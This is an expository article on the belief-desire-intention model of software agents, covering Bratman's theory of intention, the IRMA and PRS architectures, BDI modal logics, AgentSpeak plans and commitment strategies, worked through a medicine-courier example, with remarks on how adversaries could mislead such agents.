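# The belief-desire-intention model of agents and its limits in adversarial settings

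## What the model is and where it comes from

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model describes an agent by three states and a control loop that updates them and acts. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are what it would like to bring about, and intentions are what it has committed to doing. The agent can be a person, a robot or a program. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, developed the underlying theory in the 1980s, and computer scientists turned it into a design for software that has to act while the world keeps changing. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes BDI as a philosophy of human planning, a logic, and a large number of programming frameworks that use beliefs, desires and intentions as their main data structures.

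### Why an agent needs intentions

Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) is about the intentions people form for the future, as when they decide on Tuesday what they will do on Sunday. An agent that could think instantly and without using resources would have much less reason to form such intentions, because it could weigh all its options afresh at every moment and always take the best one. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons why people cannot live like that. Deliberation takes time and other resources, so an agent can do only so much of it at the moment of action. People also need to coordinate with one another and with their own future actions.

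In 1988, Bratman took up the same problem in artificial intelligence with two computer scientists, David Israel and Martha Pollack. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* compared two established approaches and found that each left out something an agent with limited time needs. In decision theory, the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. The theory takes the list of options as given and ignores the time the calculation takes. The longer a real agent calculates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. Planning programs could find a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, which decision theory left out. But until shortly before 1988, their designers typically assumed that nothing relevant would change between the start of planning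 and the start of action.

Bratman treated intention as a state of mind in its own right, whereas many philosophers had held that to intend something is just to want it and to have a suitable belief about how to get it. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues that someone who knows there is no time to both play basketball and finish a paper today can rationally want to do both, but cannot rationally intend to do both. Bratman also notes that people sometimes settle on one of several options they find equally attractive, and then plan around it even though their desires and beliefs did not favour it.

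His own everyday example is a trip home. He decides to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This is deliberation, which is choosing which goals to pursue, given one's present beliefs, desires and intentions. The decision means he has to get from the hotel to the airport. Working out how to achieve what one has decided on is means-end reasoning. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules the limousine out without weighing its merits. He then chooses between a cab and a bus by comparing speed and convenience with cost.

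The earlier intention settles whether he will fly and gives him a definite problem to think about. Together with the plan to meet the friend, it also narrows the options he has to compare. Bratman ties these functions to two demands on plans. A person's plans must be consistent with each other and with the person's beliefs, and the person must work out the means in time to carry them out. Plans can stay partial until then, so he doesn't need to choose between cab and bus on Tuesday.

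Intentions would save no effort if the agent kept reopening the question, so Bratman adds that they resist reconsideration, meaning renewed deliberation about an intention already adopted. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report, a judgement of what is desirable given what one knows now, which one has no general reason to stick to if one's view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks the comparison is misleading because reconsidering takes effort. By Sunday he will have fitted other plans around the flight, and to reconsider it he would have to check every alternative against them. It can therefore be reasonable to act on an old intention that one would have dropped on a second look. But a person who comes to believe that the flight is impossible has to think again.

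Philosophers still dispute whether intention is a separate state. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs. Critics, including Bratman, hold that such pairs cannot explain basic facts about intending. Designers of BDI models do not need to settle this dispute, because an engineering argument for storing intentions separately does not depend on it. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, consider a system that must keep choosing actions in a changing environment. It may spend its time computing if it recomputes its choice at every step, or follow a plan that no longer makes sense if it never does. Any compromise requires the system to remember which course of action it last chose, and Rao and Georgeff call the component that holds this record the system's intentions.

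### The 1988 design

The architecture Bratman and his two co-authors proposed is called IRMA (Intelligent Resource-Bounded Machine Architecture). It holds beliefs, desires and intentions, with the intentions organised into plans. It also has a plan library, a stock of ready-made recipes. Unlike an adopted plan, a recipe is closer to a belief that certain actions have certain effects under certain conditions, and an agent can know many recipes without intending to follow any of them.

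Options for action come from two components. The means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete each partial plan. For an agent who intends to read a certain book today, it might propose going to the library or the bookstore. What Bratman and colleagues call the opportunity analyzer proposes options in response to changes the agent perceives, including ways to avoid unexpected threats. These options need not serve anything the agent already intends.

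Every option then goes through a filter with two parts that work in parallel. The compatibility filter checks the option against the agent's existing plans. A compatible option goes on to deliberation, where the agent weighs it against any competing options. If the option conflicts with the plans, the agent normally gives it no further thought. The exception is the filter override, a list of conditions under which the agent will suspend part of its plans to consider a conflicting option. An option that meets one of these conditions also reaches deliberation, where the agent compares it with its original intention and may still keep that intention.

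Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty video display and brings a new picture tube because she believes the old one has burned out. When she arrives, she finds that somebody has turned the contrast off. Turning it up conflicts with her intention to replace the tube, but it is so much cheaper that it triggers the override, and after deliberating she changes her plan. In another version, Rosie notices a spare tube of a slightly different kind lying nearby. This does not trigger the override, and she fits the tube she brought. The spare might have been slightly better, but she may still have been right to ignore it if comparing the two would have kept her from other important work.

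The filter saves effort only if checking an option takes much less computation than deliberating about it. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for instance, a test that looks only at whether two actions overlap in time and place. They accept that a fast filter will sometimes let through options that conflict with the agent's plans and block options that don't. A more sensitive override misses fewer real opportunities but makes the agent waste more time on pointless second thoughts. The 1988 paper is a high-level specification, and it leaves open how an agent should monitor its plans as its beliefs change and which conditions belong in the override.

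### From the design to working software

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) was developed alongside IRMA at SRI International in California, where Israel and Pollack also worked. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, ran it on a robot called Flakey in a scenario where the robot helps astronauts on a space station and may have to interrupt an errand to deal with a failing jet. PRS keeps a database of beliefs, a set of goals, a library of procedures and a stack of the procedures now in use, which serve as its intentions. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture*, supplied a logic that captures many elements of Bratman's theory. Four years later they connected the theory to practice with a simplified interpreter and an air-traffic system then being tested at Sydney airport. Programming languages followed, and *Practical Verification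 of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) lists AgentSpeak, Jason, 3APL, Jadex, Brahms, GOAL and Gwendolen. In these languages a programmer typically writes an agent as a set of beliefs, a set of goals and a set of plans. Work on BDI agents continues, and Agiollo and Omicini count dozens of new frameworks a year that combine them with machine learning. In most BDI systems, though, the designer still writes the plans in advance and the agent only selects among them.

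A system can be called a BDI system without following Bratman closely. Pollack made this point in her part of Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a panel discussion from 1999. Any model that explains action through beliefs, desires and intentions is a BDI model. Bratman makes the narrower claim that rational agents tend to focus their reasoning on what they already intend and to bypass options that conflict with it. IRMA builds that claim in, but whether a PRS program does depends on who wrote it. Anyone judging a BDI model therefore has to look at what its intentions do, since a component called an "intention" may not filter out any options.

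### The terms, and a worked case

Suppose a courier leaves a depot at 11:00 and must bring medicine to a clinic by noon.

| Term | Meaning | The courier |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | What the agent takes to be true of the world, itself and other agents; it may be false | The main road is open |
| Desire | A state of affairs the agent would like to bring about; desires may conflict | To deliver by noon; to have a long break at 11:15 |
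| Goal | A desire the agent has chosen to pursue; its goals must be consistent with each other | The medicine is at the clinic by noon |
| Intention | A course of action the agent has committed itself to, which limits what it goes on to consider | To drive there by the main road |
| Deliberation | Deciding which goals to pursue | Choosing the delivery over the break |
| Means-end reasoning | Working out how to achieve what the agent has decided on | Finding a route |
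| Plan library | The stock of recipes from which the agent picks its plans | The routes the courier knows |
| Commitment strategy | The rule that says when the agent drops an intention | Give up the main road only on coming to believe that it is blocked |
| Reconsideration | Reopening deliberation about an intention already adopted | Asking on the way whether to go on with the trip |

Usage in the literature varies. Agiollo and Omicini apply the word "intention" to any desire the agent has adopted for active pursuit, which makes it nearly the same as a goal. Bratman, Israel and Pollack use "deliberation" for any weighing of options that have passed the filter, including the choice of means. In adversarial settings it helps to distinguish the goal from the course of action, because an opponent can interfere with one without affecting the other. If an opponent blocks the main road, a courier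 who intended to take it can no longer do so, but can keep the goal of delivering by noon and look for another route. An opponent who persuades the courier not to deliver at all has changed the goal.

### Agency, and somebody who interferes with it

Agency is the ability to choose one's own goals and to make and carry out effective plans for them. In *Agency in the Age of AI*, Swarup (2025) takes a similar definition from Bratman's later work and imagines an adversary whose purpose is to limit or reduce the agent's agency. For modelling, it is more useful to define an adversary slightly more widely, as an agent that aims to defeat another agent's plans or reduce its agency. For example, a thief who wants the medicine needs only to stop this one delivery and may not care what the courier chooses to do afterwards. Swarup lists six ways his adversary might go further, several of them aimed at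 how the agent forms its beliefs, desires and plans.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack, founders of the BDI model, wanted their agent to cope with a world that changes during deliberation, rather than with adversaries. They remark that even where no other human or robot is present, "nature often intrudes". The early applications had the same focus. In *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, Georgeff and Ingrand used two copies of PRS to handle malfunctions in the space shuttle's thruster system and tested them against a simulator. In one test, a pressure sensor jams at 170 psi, when the normal pressure is about 245 psi, and sets off a false alarm. Before trusting the alarm, the copy that receives it requests a pressure reading from the other copy, which has already detected that two sensors on the same tank disagree.

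That check works well against a broken part, but an opponent who knew about it could falsify both sensors so that their readings agreed. The courier can face the same problem. At 11:10 the courier receives a false message that the main road is closed, sent by someone who wants the medicine to be late. A BDI model can easily represent the courier's false belief and the resulting detour. It is much less clear what in the model could represent the sender, or anyone else who interferes with an agent's beliefs, desires or planning.

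## How to specify a BDI agent

To find where someone could interfere with an agent, we first need a complete description of how it works without interference. Rao and Georgeff's 1995 paper gives a way to write one, starting from the features of a domain and ending with a control loop. Its main example is air traffic. The system has to estimate when each arriving aircraft will land, put the aircraft in a good order, assign new landing times, instruct the pilots and check that they comply.

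The courier is a smaller example. The main road crosses a bridge 15 minutes from the depot, and the whole trip by this route takes 30 minutes. The ring road starts at the depot and takes 50 minutes. A courier who leaves at 11:00 therefore arrives before noon by either route, at 11:30 over the bridge or at 11:50 by the ring road. A courier who reaches the bridge at 11:15 and finds it closed has to return to the depot to take the ring road, and arrives at 12:20. A courier who turns back after 11:05 arrives after noon.

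### Checking the domain

Rao and Georgeff argue that a system needs beliefs, desires and intentions if its domain has six characteristics.

| Characteristic | Air traffic | The courier |
|---|---|---|
| The environment can develop in many ways | Wind, runway conditions and other aircraft change unpredictably | The bridge may close |
| The system can act in many ways | It can ask an aircraft to change speed, lengthen or shorten its path, or hold | Take the bridge or the ring road |
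| It has many objectives, perhaps not all achievable together | Land flight QF001 at 19:00 and QF003 at 19:01, and get the most out of the runway | Deliver by noon and have a long break at 11:15 |
| The best action depends on the environment, not on the system's internal state | The right speed depends on the wind, not on the computer | The better route depends on the roads |
| One observation never reveals the whole environment | Some aircraft report the wind at some places and times | The courier sees only the road ahead |
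| The world changes about as fast as the system computes and acts | The wind can shift during the calculation or during the flight | The bridge can close during the drive |

The three states follow from this list. A system that senses only part of a changing environment needs a stored picture of it, which it updates after each observation. Rao and Georgeff call this picture the system's beliefs rather than its knowledge, because it rests on assumptions that sometimes fail, such as the accuracy of the sensors. The system also needs information about its objectives and their priorities, which are called its desires. Unlike beliefs, desires don't have to be stored, because a program could compute them whenever it needed them. Intentions need to be stored because of the last characteristic, which makes constant recalculation as risky as none at all. If the environment didn't change while the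 system was computing, ordinary decision theory would be enough.

The list treats other aircraft as part of a changing environment, much like the wind. That is harmless at an airport, but a designer should notice it before applying the model where someone has reason to mislead the system.

### From a decision tree to possible worlds

In a decision tree, the agent picks the branch at each choice node, and the environment picks it at each chance node. Each chance branch has a probability, and each path ends in an outcome with a payoff. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991, online since 2013) gives an algorithm that turns such a tree into a set of possible worlds.

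The algorithm starts at the root and looks for chance nodes. For each state that a chance node can produce, it copies the tree, deletes the node and connects the branch that led to it to the subtree for that state. It repeats this on the copies until no chance nodes remain. Each resulting tree is one possible world, which contains only the agent's choices and their payoffs. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities on the chance branches used to build it.

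In one worked example, Phil is a member of the House of Representatives. He can run for the House again, which he is sure to win, or run for the Senate, and he can hold an opinion poll before he decides. Keeping his House seat is worth 200 to him, winning a Senate seat is worth 300, and losing the Senate race is worth 100. The poll and the Senate race each have two possible outcomes, which gives four possible worlds.

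Phil's intention depends on his rule for deliberation. Under maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, he has an unconditional intention to stand for the House, whether or not he holds a poll, because a Senate race could leave him with 100. If he maximises expected value, he holds the poll, and his intention is conditional on the result. He runs for the Senate if a majority approves and stands for the House if it does not. At these payoffs, the Senate has the higher expected value when his chance p of winning is above one half, since 300p + 100(1 − p) > 200 exactly when p > 1/2.

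Three relations then connect the agent's present situation to these worlds:

- The belief relation leads to the worlds the agent thinks possible, with their probabilities.
- The desire relation leads to worlds whose paths carry payoffs. It can leave out paths the agent has no interest in. Phil believes that he could retire, but he doesn't take the idea seriously, so retirement is a branch in his belief worlds and not in his desire worlds.
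- The intention relation leads to worlds that keep only the paths chosen in deliberation.

The model represents uncertainty about the facts as several worlds, and the agent's possible actions as branches within each world. In the air-traffic case, each possible wind speed at a given point on the route gives one belief world, whose branches are the speeds and heights at which the aircraft could fly. The desire worlds contain only the paths that reach the airport at the required time, and the intention worlds contain only the best of those, judged by fuel use and similar measures.

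The courier faces one chance event, so there are two possible worlds, one with the bridge open and one with it closed. Suppose the payoff is how many minutes before noon the courier arrives, with lateness counted as negative. The ring road gives 10 in both worlds. The bridge route gives 30 if the bridge is open and −20 if it is closed. If the bridge is open with probability p, the bridge route's expected payoff is 30p − 20(1 − p), or 50p − 20, which exceeds 10 when p is above 0.6. A courier who is 90 per cent sure the bridge is open and maximises expected value should take it, while a maximin courier takes the ring road at any p below 1. The specification should include the decision rule, because two agents with the same beliefs and desires can form opposite intentions if they use different rules.

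### The axioms

Designers often have no good estimates of probabilities and payoffs, so Rao and Georgeff also give a version without numbers. An agent believes a proposition if it is true in all the agent's belief worlds, and the same test applies to desires and intentions. This version cannot represent degrees of belief. A courier who is 90 per cent sure that the bridge is open must either keep the world where it is closed, and so not believe that it is open, or drop that world and ignore the chance that the bridge is closed.

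For belief, they use a standard modal logic called KD45, named after its four axioms. BEL(φ) means that the agent believes φ, → means "implies" and ¬ means "not".

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K | BEL(φ) ∧ BEL(φ → ψ) → BEL(ψ) | The agent believes what follows from its beliefs |
| D | BEL(φ) → ¬BEL(¬φ) | Its beliefs do not contradict each other |
| 4 | BEL(φ) → BEL(BEL(φ)) | If it believes something, it believes that it does |
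| 5 | ¬BEL(φ) → BEL(¬BEL(φ)) | If it does not believe something, it believes that it does not |

Desires and intentions, written DES and INTEND, obey only K and D. A rule called necessitation also applies to all three attitudes, so the agent believes, desires and intends every logical truth. Together with K, this rule makes the agent logically omniscient, meaning it draws every consequence of what it believes without any computation. No real agent does that, and the running systems described below do not assume it.

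Rao and Georgeff say that desires may be incompatible with each other, but they adopt axiom D, which makes them consistent. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) note in *BDI Logics* that the operator was originally called GOAL and that a later paper renamed it DES, so it describes goals rather than desires. A specification has to settle the courier's conflict between the delivery and the break before this logic can represent the courier's goals.

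KD45 leaves out the axiom BEL(φ) → φ, which would make every belief true. A model of deception depends on that omission, but a mistake in specifying the belief relation can bring the axiom back. Axiom 5 requires the relation to be Euclidean, which means that if worlds u and v are both accessible from w, then v is accessible from u. Fasli (2001), in *Heterogeneous BDI Agents I*, calls this property symmetry. Suppose a designer takes the term literally and builds a relation that is symmetric, transitive and serial (every world has at least one world accessible from it). Some world u is then accessible from w, w is accessible from u by symmetry, and so w is accessible from itself by transitivity. The actual world is therefore always among the belief worlds, so the agent can never believe anything false and nobody can deceive it.

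### Three kinds of realism

The axioms so far treat belief, desire and intention separately. Conditions that connect them are called realism, and the literature has three main versions. Each formula φ in the table stands for something the agent can bring about at some future time, such as a delivery by 11:30.

| Version | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | BEL(φ) → DES(φ); DES(φ) → INTEND(φ) | The agent desires whatever it believes, and intends whatever it desires |
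| Strong realism | INTEND(φ) → DES(φ); DES(φ) → BEL(φ) | It intends only what it desires, and desires only what it believes to be an option |
| Weak realism | INTEND(φ) → ¬DES(¬φ); INTEND(φ) → ¬BEL(¬φ); DES(φ) → ¬BEL(¬φ) | It neither intends nor desires what it believes to be impossible, and its intentions do not contradict its desires |

Realism comes from the logic of Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, computer scientists who formalised Bratman's theory at about the same time as Rao and Georgeff. It makes an agent adopt as goals things that will happen anyway, such as the sunrise. It also turns side effects into intentions. Suppose a patient intends to have a tooth filled (φ) and believes that this always brings pain (φ → ψ). By realism the patient also desires and intends that φ → ψ, and axiom K then yields an intention to suffer pain. In Fasli's graver example, an agent intends to bomb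 a weapons factory and believes that this will kill the children in a nearby school, so under realism the agent also intends to kill the children. Bratman held that people do not intend everything they expect to result from their actions, and a model used to judge responsibility needs to keep that distinction.

Strong realism avoids the problem. In their 1991 logic, Rao and Georgeff define it as the condition that every belief world has a corresponding goal world, which keeps some of its branches and adds none. A courier who thinks the bridge may be open or closed can have the goal of delivering by noon, because the ring road makes this possible in both worlds. Delivery by 11:30 is possible only with the bridge open, so strong realism rules it out as a goal. Weak realism allows it, since the courier does not believe it to be impossible.

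Weak realism came out of a comparison of the other two. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991), Rao and Georgeff found that their logic handled all the side-effect problems but captured only a weak form of another of Bratman's principles. He had argued that a rational agent must not intend what it believes it will not do, but may intend something without believing it will succeed. Weak realism satisfies all nine conditions of this type that Fasli lists, while each of the other two fails three.

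Weak realism does not suit every agent. Fasli points out that an air-traffic controller should be cautious, which suits strong realism, while an agent that trades shares has to take risks. Rao and Georgeff also deny that there is one correct set of axioms. A reader of someone else's model should check the formulas rather than the label, because Meyer and colleagues use "strong realism" for both Rao and Georgeff's position and Cohen and Levesque's, which is nearly the reverse.

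The 1991 logic also connects intentions to events. An agent that intends a single basic action performs it: INTEND(does(e)) → does(e). "Does" includes failed attempts, since a failed bank robbery leaves the world in a different state from no attempt at all. Meyer and colleagues find the axiom rather strict, because an agent may have good reason to wait. Another axiom, done(e) → BEL(done(e)), makes the agent aware of every basic event that has occurred, though not necessarily of whether it succeeded, so a designer who wants to model secret interference has to drop this axiom.

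### The interpreter, line by line

A designer can use the logic to specify an agent and check its design in advance, but the agent cannot run on the logic because a theorem prover may take unlimited time to reach an answer. Rao and Georgeff therefore describe an abstract interpreter that stores beliefs, desires and intentions as data, keeps a queue of events and repeats a fixed cycle of steps.

1. Generate options. The interpreter reads the event queue and lists the courses of action that the events call for.
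2. Deliberate. It selects some of these options.
3. Update intentions. It adds the selected options to the stored intentions.
4. Execute. If an intention calls for a basic action at this moment, the agent performs it.
5. Take in events. Whatever has happened outside during the cycle joins the queue.
6. Drop what is achieved. The interpreter removes desires that have come true and intentions that the agent has carried out.
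7. Drop what is impossible. It removes desires and intentions that the agent can no longer fulfil.

Because the agent reads the queue once per cycle, it can't react to anything faster than one cycle takes. Incoming events change the agent's beliefs, subject to a check that each new belief is compatible with the rest, so the loop has no separate line for belief changes. Agiollo and Omicini describe what is now the usual arrangement, in which a belief revision function compares new observations with existing beliefs before the agent generates any options. This function can catch contradictions, but it will accept a false report that is consistent with everything the agent already believes.

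The last two steps embody the agent's commitment strategy, and different strategies produce very different agents.

The first two steps have to be fast, and the abstract version does not explain how to make them fast. *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence), a textbook chapter by Singh, Rao and Georgeff, addresses this with a simplified version of PRS. Beliefs are plain facts, with no "or" and no "if". Each plan names the event that triggers it and a precondition. The option generator returns every plan whose trigger matches an event in the queue and whose precondition the agent believes. If it returns several, the agent looks for a higher-level plan for choosing between them. If it has none, it chooses at random.

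They illustrate this loop with John, who is thirsty and has two plans, to drink soda or to drink tap water. The deliberator happens to pick soda, which creates the subgoal of getting a bottle from the refrigerator. John opens the door and finds no soda, so he drops the intention. A procedure at the end of the loop puts the original goal back on the event queue, and in the next cycle he chooses water. He can recover because the program stores the goal separately from the plan that failed.

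### AgentSpeak(L)

In 1996, Rao turned this design into a programming language, AgentSpeak(L). *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) describes the language's two types of goal. An achievement goal is a state the agent aims to bring about, and a test goal is a question it tries to answer from its beliefs.

A plan has a trigger, a context and a body. The trigger is an event, such as a new goal or a changed belief. The context is a list of conditions that must follow from the agent's current beliefs. The body is a sequence of actions and further goals. The courier needs two plans, written here in Jason, a widely used implementation of the language. T is the number of minutes since 11:00.

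```
+!deliver : at(depot) & open(bridge) & time(T) & T <= 30
    <- drive(bridge); drive(clinic); hand_over.

+!deliver : at(depot) & time(T) & T <= 10
    <- ring_road(clinic); hand_over.
```

The first line of each plan gives the trigger, which is the arrival of the goal to deliver, and then the context after the colon. The body follows the arrow. The time limits are the latest departure times for reaching the clinic by noon, 11:30 over the bridge and 11:10 by the ring road.

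Three selection functions control how the program runs. The event selection function picks one of the waiting events. The agent then finds the applicable plans, which are those whose trigger matches the event and whose context holds. The option selection function picks one applicable plan, which becomes a new intention or extends an existing one. The intention selection function picks the intention whose next step the agent will carry out. By default, Jason takes the oldest event, takes the first applicable plan in the program text, and rotates among the intentions one step at a time. The order in which the plans are written can therefore determine what the agent does.

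AgentSpeak(L) is narrower than the theory. It has no separate store of desires, so a programmer has to choose between the delivery and the break in advance or write plans that make the choice. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) calls the set of applicable plans the "desire set", which can mislead because these plans are ways of reaching a goal, not things the agent wants. AgentSpeak(L) also has no equivalent of the last two steps of the abstract loop, so an intention normally runs to the end of its body even if the goal came true earlier by luck.

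The plan library also limits what the agent can do. The Sydney system, OASIS, ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and others for tasks such as sequencing and modelling the wind. An aircraft can often meet its landing time in many ways, such as flying low at full speed, but Rao and Georgeff report that the library held only the most fuel-efficient ones. Plans are easy to change, because adding one does not require rewriting the others. When plans replaced FORTRAN rules in an air combat simulator, changing the pilots' tactics took less than a day instead of two months.

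### An undisturbed run of the courier

At 11:00 the courier believes that the bridge is open and receives the goal to deliver. The table shows the cycles in which something changes. The time in the second column is also one of the courier's beliefs.

| Cycle | Time | Other beliefs | Goal | Bridge plan | Ring road plan | Intention at the start of the action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
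| 1 | 11:00 | At depot; bridge open | Deliver | Applicable, selected | Applicable, not selected | Drive to bridge; drive to clinic; hand over | Drive to bridge |
| 2 | 11:15 | At bridge; bridge open | Deliver | In use | Not applicable | Drive to clinic; hand over | Drive to clinic |
| 3 | 11:30 | At clinic; bridge open | Deliver | In use | Not applicable | Hand over | Hand over |
| 4 | 11:30 | At clinic; bridge open; delivered | None | Finished | Not applicable | None | None |

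In cycle 1 the only event waiting is the new goal, so the event selection function selects it. Both plans have a trigger that matches the goal, and both contexts hold because the courier is at the depot, the bridge is open and T is 0. The option selection function selects the bridge plan because it comes first. The courier then has a single intention containing that plan's three steps.

In cycle 2 the courier observes its new position. This change of belief is an event, but it triggers no plan, so the agent continues with its intention. The contexts of the ring road plan and the bridge plan now both fail, because they require the courier to be at the depot. The courier still follows the bridge plan, because the agent checks a context only when it adopts a plan. In cycle 4 the courier observes that the medicine has arrived, half an hour before the deadline, and has nothing left to do.

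### Specification errors and their signs

A trace like this one can also help find mistakes. The errors below are easy to make, and each has a sign to look for.

| Error | In the courier model | Sign in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context condition | The bridge plan does not ask whether the bridge is open | The agent selects the plan in a cycle in which it believes the bridge is closed |
| Mismatched names | The sensor reports `bridge(open)`, but the plan asks for `open(bridge)` | The bridge plan is never applicable, though the beliefs seem to satisfy it |
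| No updating of beliefs | Nothing reports the courier's position | The courier still believes it is at the depot at 11:15 |
| Assumed success | The bridge plan adds the belief "delivered" as its last step | "Delivered" appears without any observation to support it |
| Missing deadline | The ring road plan has no time limit | An intention appears at 11:20 with 50 minutes of driving left |
| Action written as a goal | The goal is to cross the bridge instead of to deliver | With the bridge closed the goal has no applicable plan, though the ring road would do |
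| Duplicate goal | Two events ask for the same delivery | Two intentions exist for one parcel, and the second tries to hand it over again |

A designer who works from the definition of AgentSpeak alone is particularly at risk of building an agent whose beliefs never change. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) notes that AgentSpeak provides no mechanism for updating beliefs, and that Jason adds one based on what the agent perceives. AgentSpeak(L) also does not test whether a new intention fits the existing ones, so an agent can adopt duplicate goals. The abstract architecture requires such a test for every change to the intentions, but in AgentSpeak(L) a designer who wants consistent intentions has to program it.

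An undisturbed run exposes only some of these mistakes. If the specification left out the condition that the bridge is open, or the deadline on the ring road, the courier's trace would be the same as the one above. To find the other mistakes, a designer has to vary the courier's starting beliefs and start time. If the courier already believes at 11:00 that the bridge is closed, only the ring road plan should be applicable, and the medicine should arrive at 11:50. If the courier starts at 11:20 with the same belief, neither plan should be applicable, because no route reaches the clinic by noon.

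A change during the trip is harder to handle. Suppose the bridge closes at 11:10 and the courier hears of it at once. The new belief enters the belief base, but the courier checked the context of the bridge plan at 11:00 and will not check it again. Unless the designer has written a plan for this event or a rule for dropping the intention, the courier keeps driving toward a bridge it believes is closed.

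## How to set when the agent reconsiders its plans

A commitment strategy determines when an agent may drop an intention. A courier agent that keeps driving toward a bridge it believes is closed has such a strategy, even if its designer never chose one, because it keeps each intention until the plan ends. Rao and Georgeff defined three strategies in 1991, which differ in what must change in the agent's beliefs or goals before it may drop an intention.

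### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

In the formulas, the future is a tree of paths. ◇φ means φ becomes true at some point on a path. "Inevitable" means on every path from now on, and "optional" means on at least one. X U Y means X holds until Y does, or forever if Y never comes true. GOAL is the 1991 name for the operator DES. In the table, φ is the result the agent wants, such as "the medicine is at the clinic", and I is short for INTEND(inevitable ◇φ), the intention that φ will come true on every path.

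| Strategy | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | I → inevitable (I U BEL(φ)) | The agent keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | I → inevitable (I U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ))) | It keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded or no longer believes it can |
| Open-minded | I → inevitable (I U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ))) | It keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded or no longer has the result as a goal |

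The formulas fix the earliest moment at which the agent may give up. A separate axiom requires it to drop every intention eventually.

Doubt is enough to meet the single-minded condition and release the agent, because a courier who admits even one belief world in which both roads are closed no longer believes that delivery is possible. Cohen and Levesque's version, as Meyer and colleagues present it, holds the agent to its goal φ until it believes that φ will never come true, which takes much more than doubt. A designer who expects somebody to spread doubt should prefer Cohen and Levesque's version.

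The agent must believe that φ is already true, not just that it will be. Meyer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rescuer who intends to save a girl called Little Nell. The rescuer is confident of success, concludes that she will be safe, and so drops the intention to save her. If the future is modelled as branching, the rescuer believes only that some path leads to her safety, which is no reason to drop the intention.

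An agent can use different strategies for its ends and its means. Rao and Georgeff single out an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. A courier of this kind could give up the delivery if its goals changed, but while it kept that goal, it would stay on the main road until it stopped believing the road could get it there.

Rao and Georgeff then prove what each kind of agent will achieve. A blind agent always comes to believe that it has succeeded, because it cannot hold the intention forever and the axiom lets it stop only when it believes this. A single-minded agent reaches the same belief only if it believes until then that success is possible. An open-minded agent must keep the goal until then. To actually succeed, an agent must also have true beliefs. Rao and Georgeff concede that the agent cannot control the conditions on the single-minded and open-minded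 agents. They replace these with conditions on the agent's own conduct, requiring it to do only what it intends and keep its beliefs along the way. They expect an agent to keep its beliefs "in a world free of surprises".

An adversary can create the surprises that make an agent reconsider its plans. It can get a single-minded courier to abandon a delivery by making it doubt that the roads are passable. It can stop an open-minded courier in the same way, or by changing the courier's goals. Even a blind courier will stop if a false message convinces it that somebody else has already delivered the medicine.

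The word "blind" has a second meaning in the literature. In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff describe a blindly committed agent as one that "denies any changes to its beliefs or desires" that conflict with its commitments. A courier that is blind in the 1991 sense can believe that the bridge is closed and drive on anyway, whereas one that is blind in the 1995 sense never accepts the report. Both drive the same way, but they will pass different information to anyone who relies on their beliefs.

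### The Tileworld experiments

The axioms do not show which strategy works best. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared strategies by simulation in 1991, using a simplified version of Tileworld, a test environment that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built. The original Tileworld agent moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes and avoiding obstacles while objects appear and disappear. Kinny and Georgeff's agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. Simari and Parsons list the other simplifications in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*: the agent has perfect knowledge of the world without using any resources to get it, and it plans a correct route to one hole at a time.

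Kinny and Georgeff compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before they deliberate again, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every step, and with others in between. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. Leask writes in *GROVE*, a doctoral thesis on intention revision, that agents that dropped impossible intentions at once did better in most cases than agents that never reconsidered. The most effective policy was to reconsider in response to certain changes in the environment.

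Schut and Wooldridge ran a similar comparison in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001). They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved. Their grid was 20 squares by 20, each hole was worth 10 points, and holes lasted between 240 and 960 steps of the world's clock. Dynamism, the number of steps the world's clock advances for each step of the agent, ranged from 1 to 80. At 80, a hole stayed open for only 3 to 12 of the agent's moves. Making a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps for each setting.

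When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, and the cautious agent overtook it at a dynamism of about 28. At that rate a hole lasts for roughly 9 to 34 moves, and crossing the grid can take 19, so the hole an agent is heading for will often vanish before the agent gets there. When planning took 4 steps, the cautious agent's performance fell the most because it made a new plan after every move.

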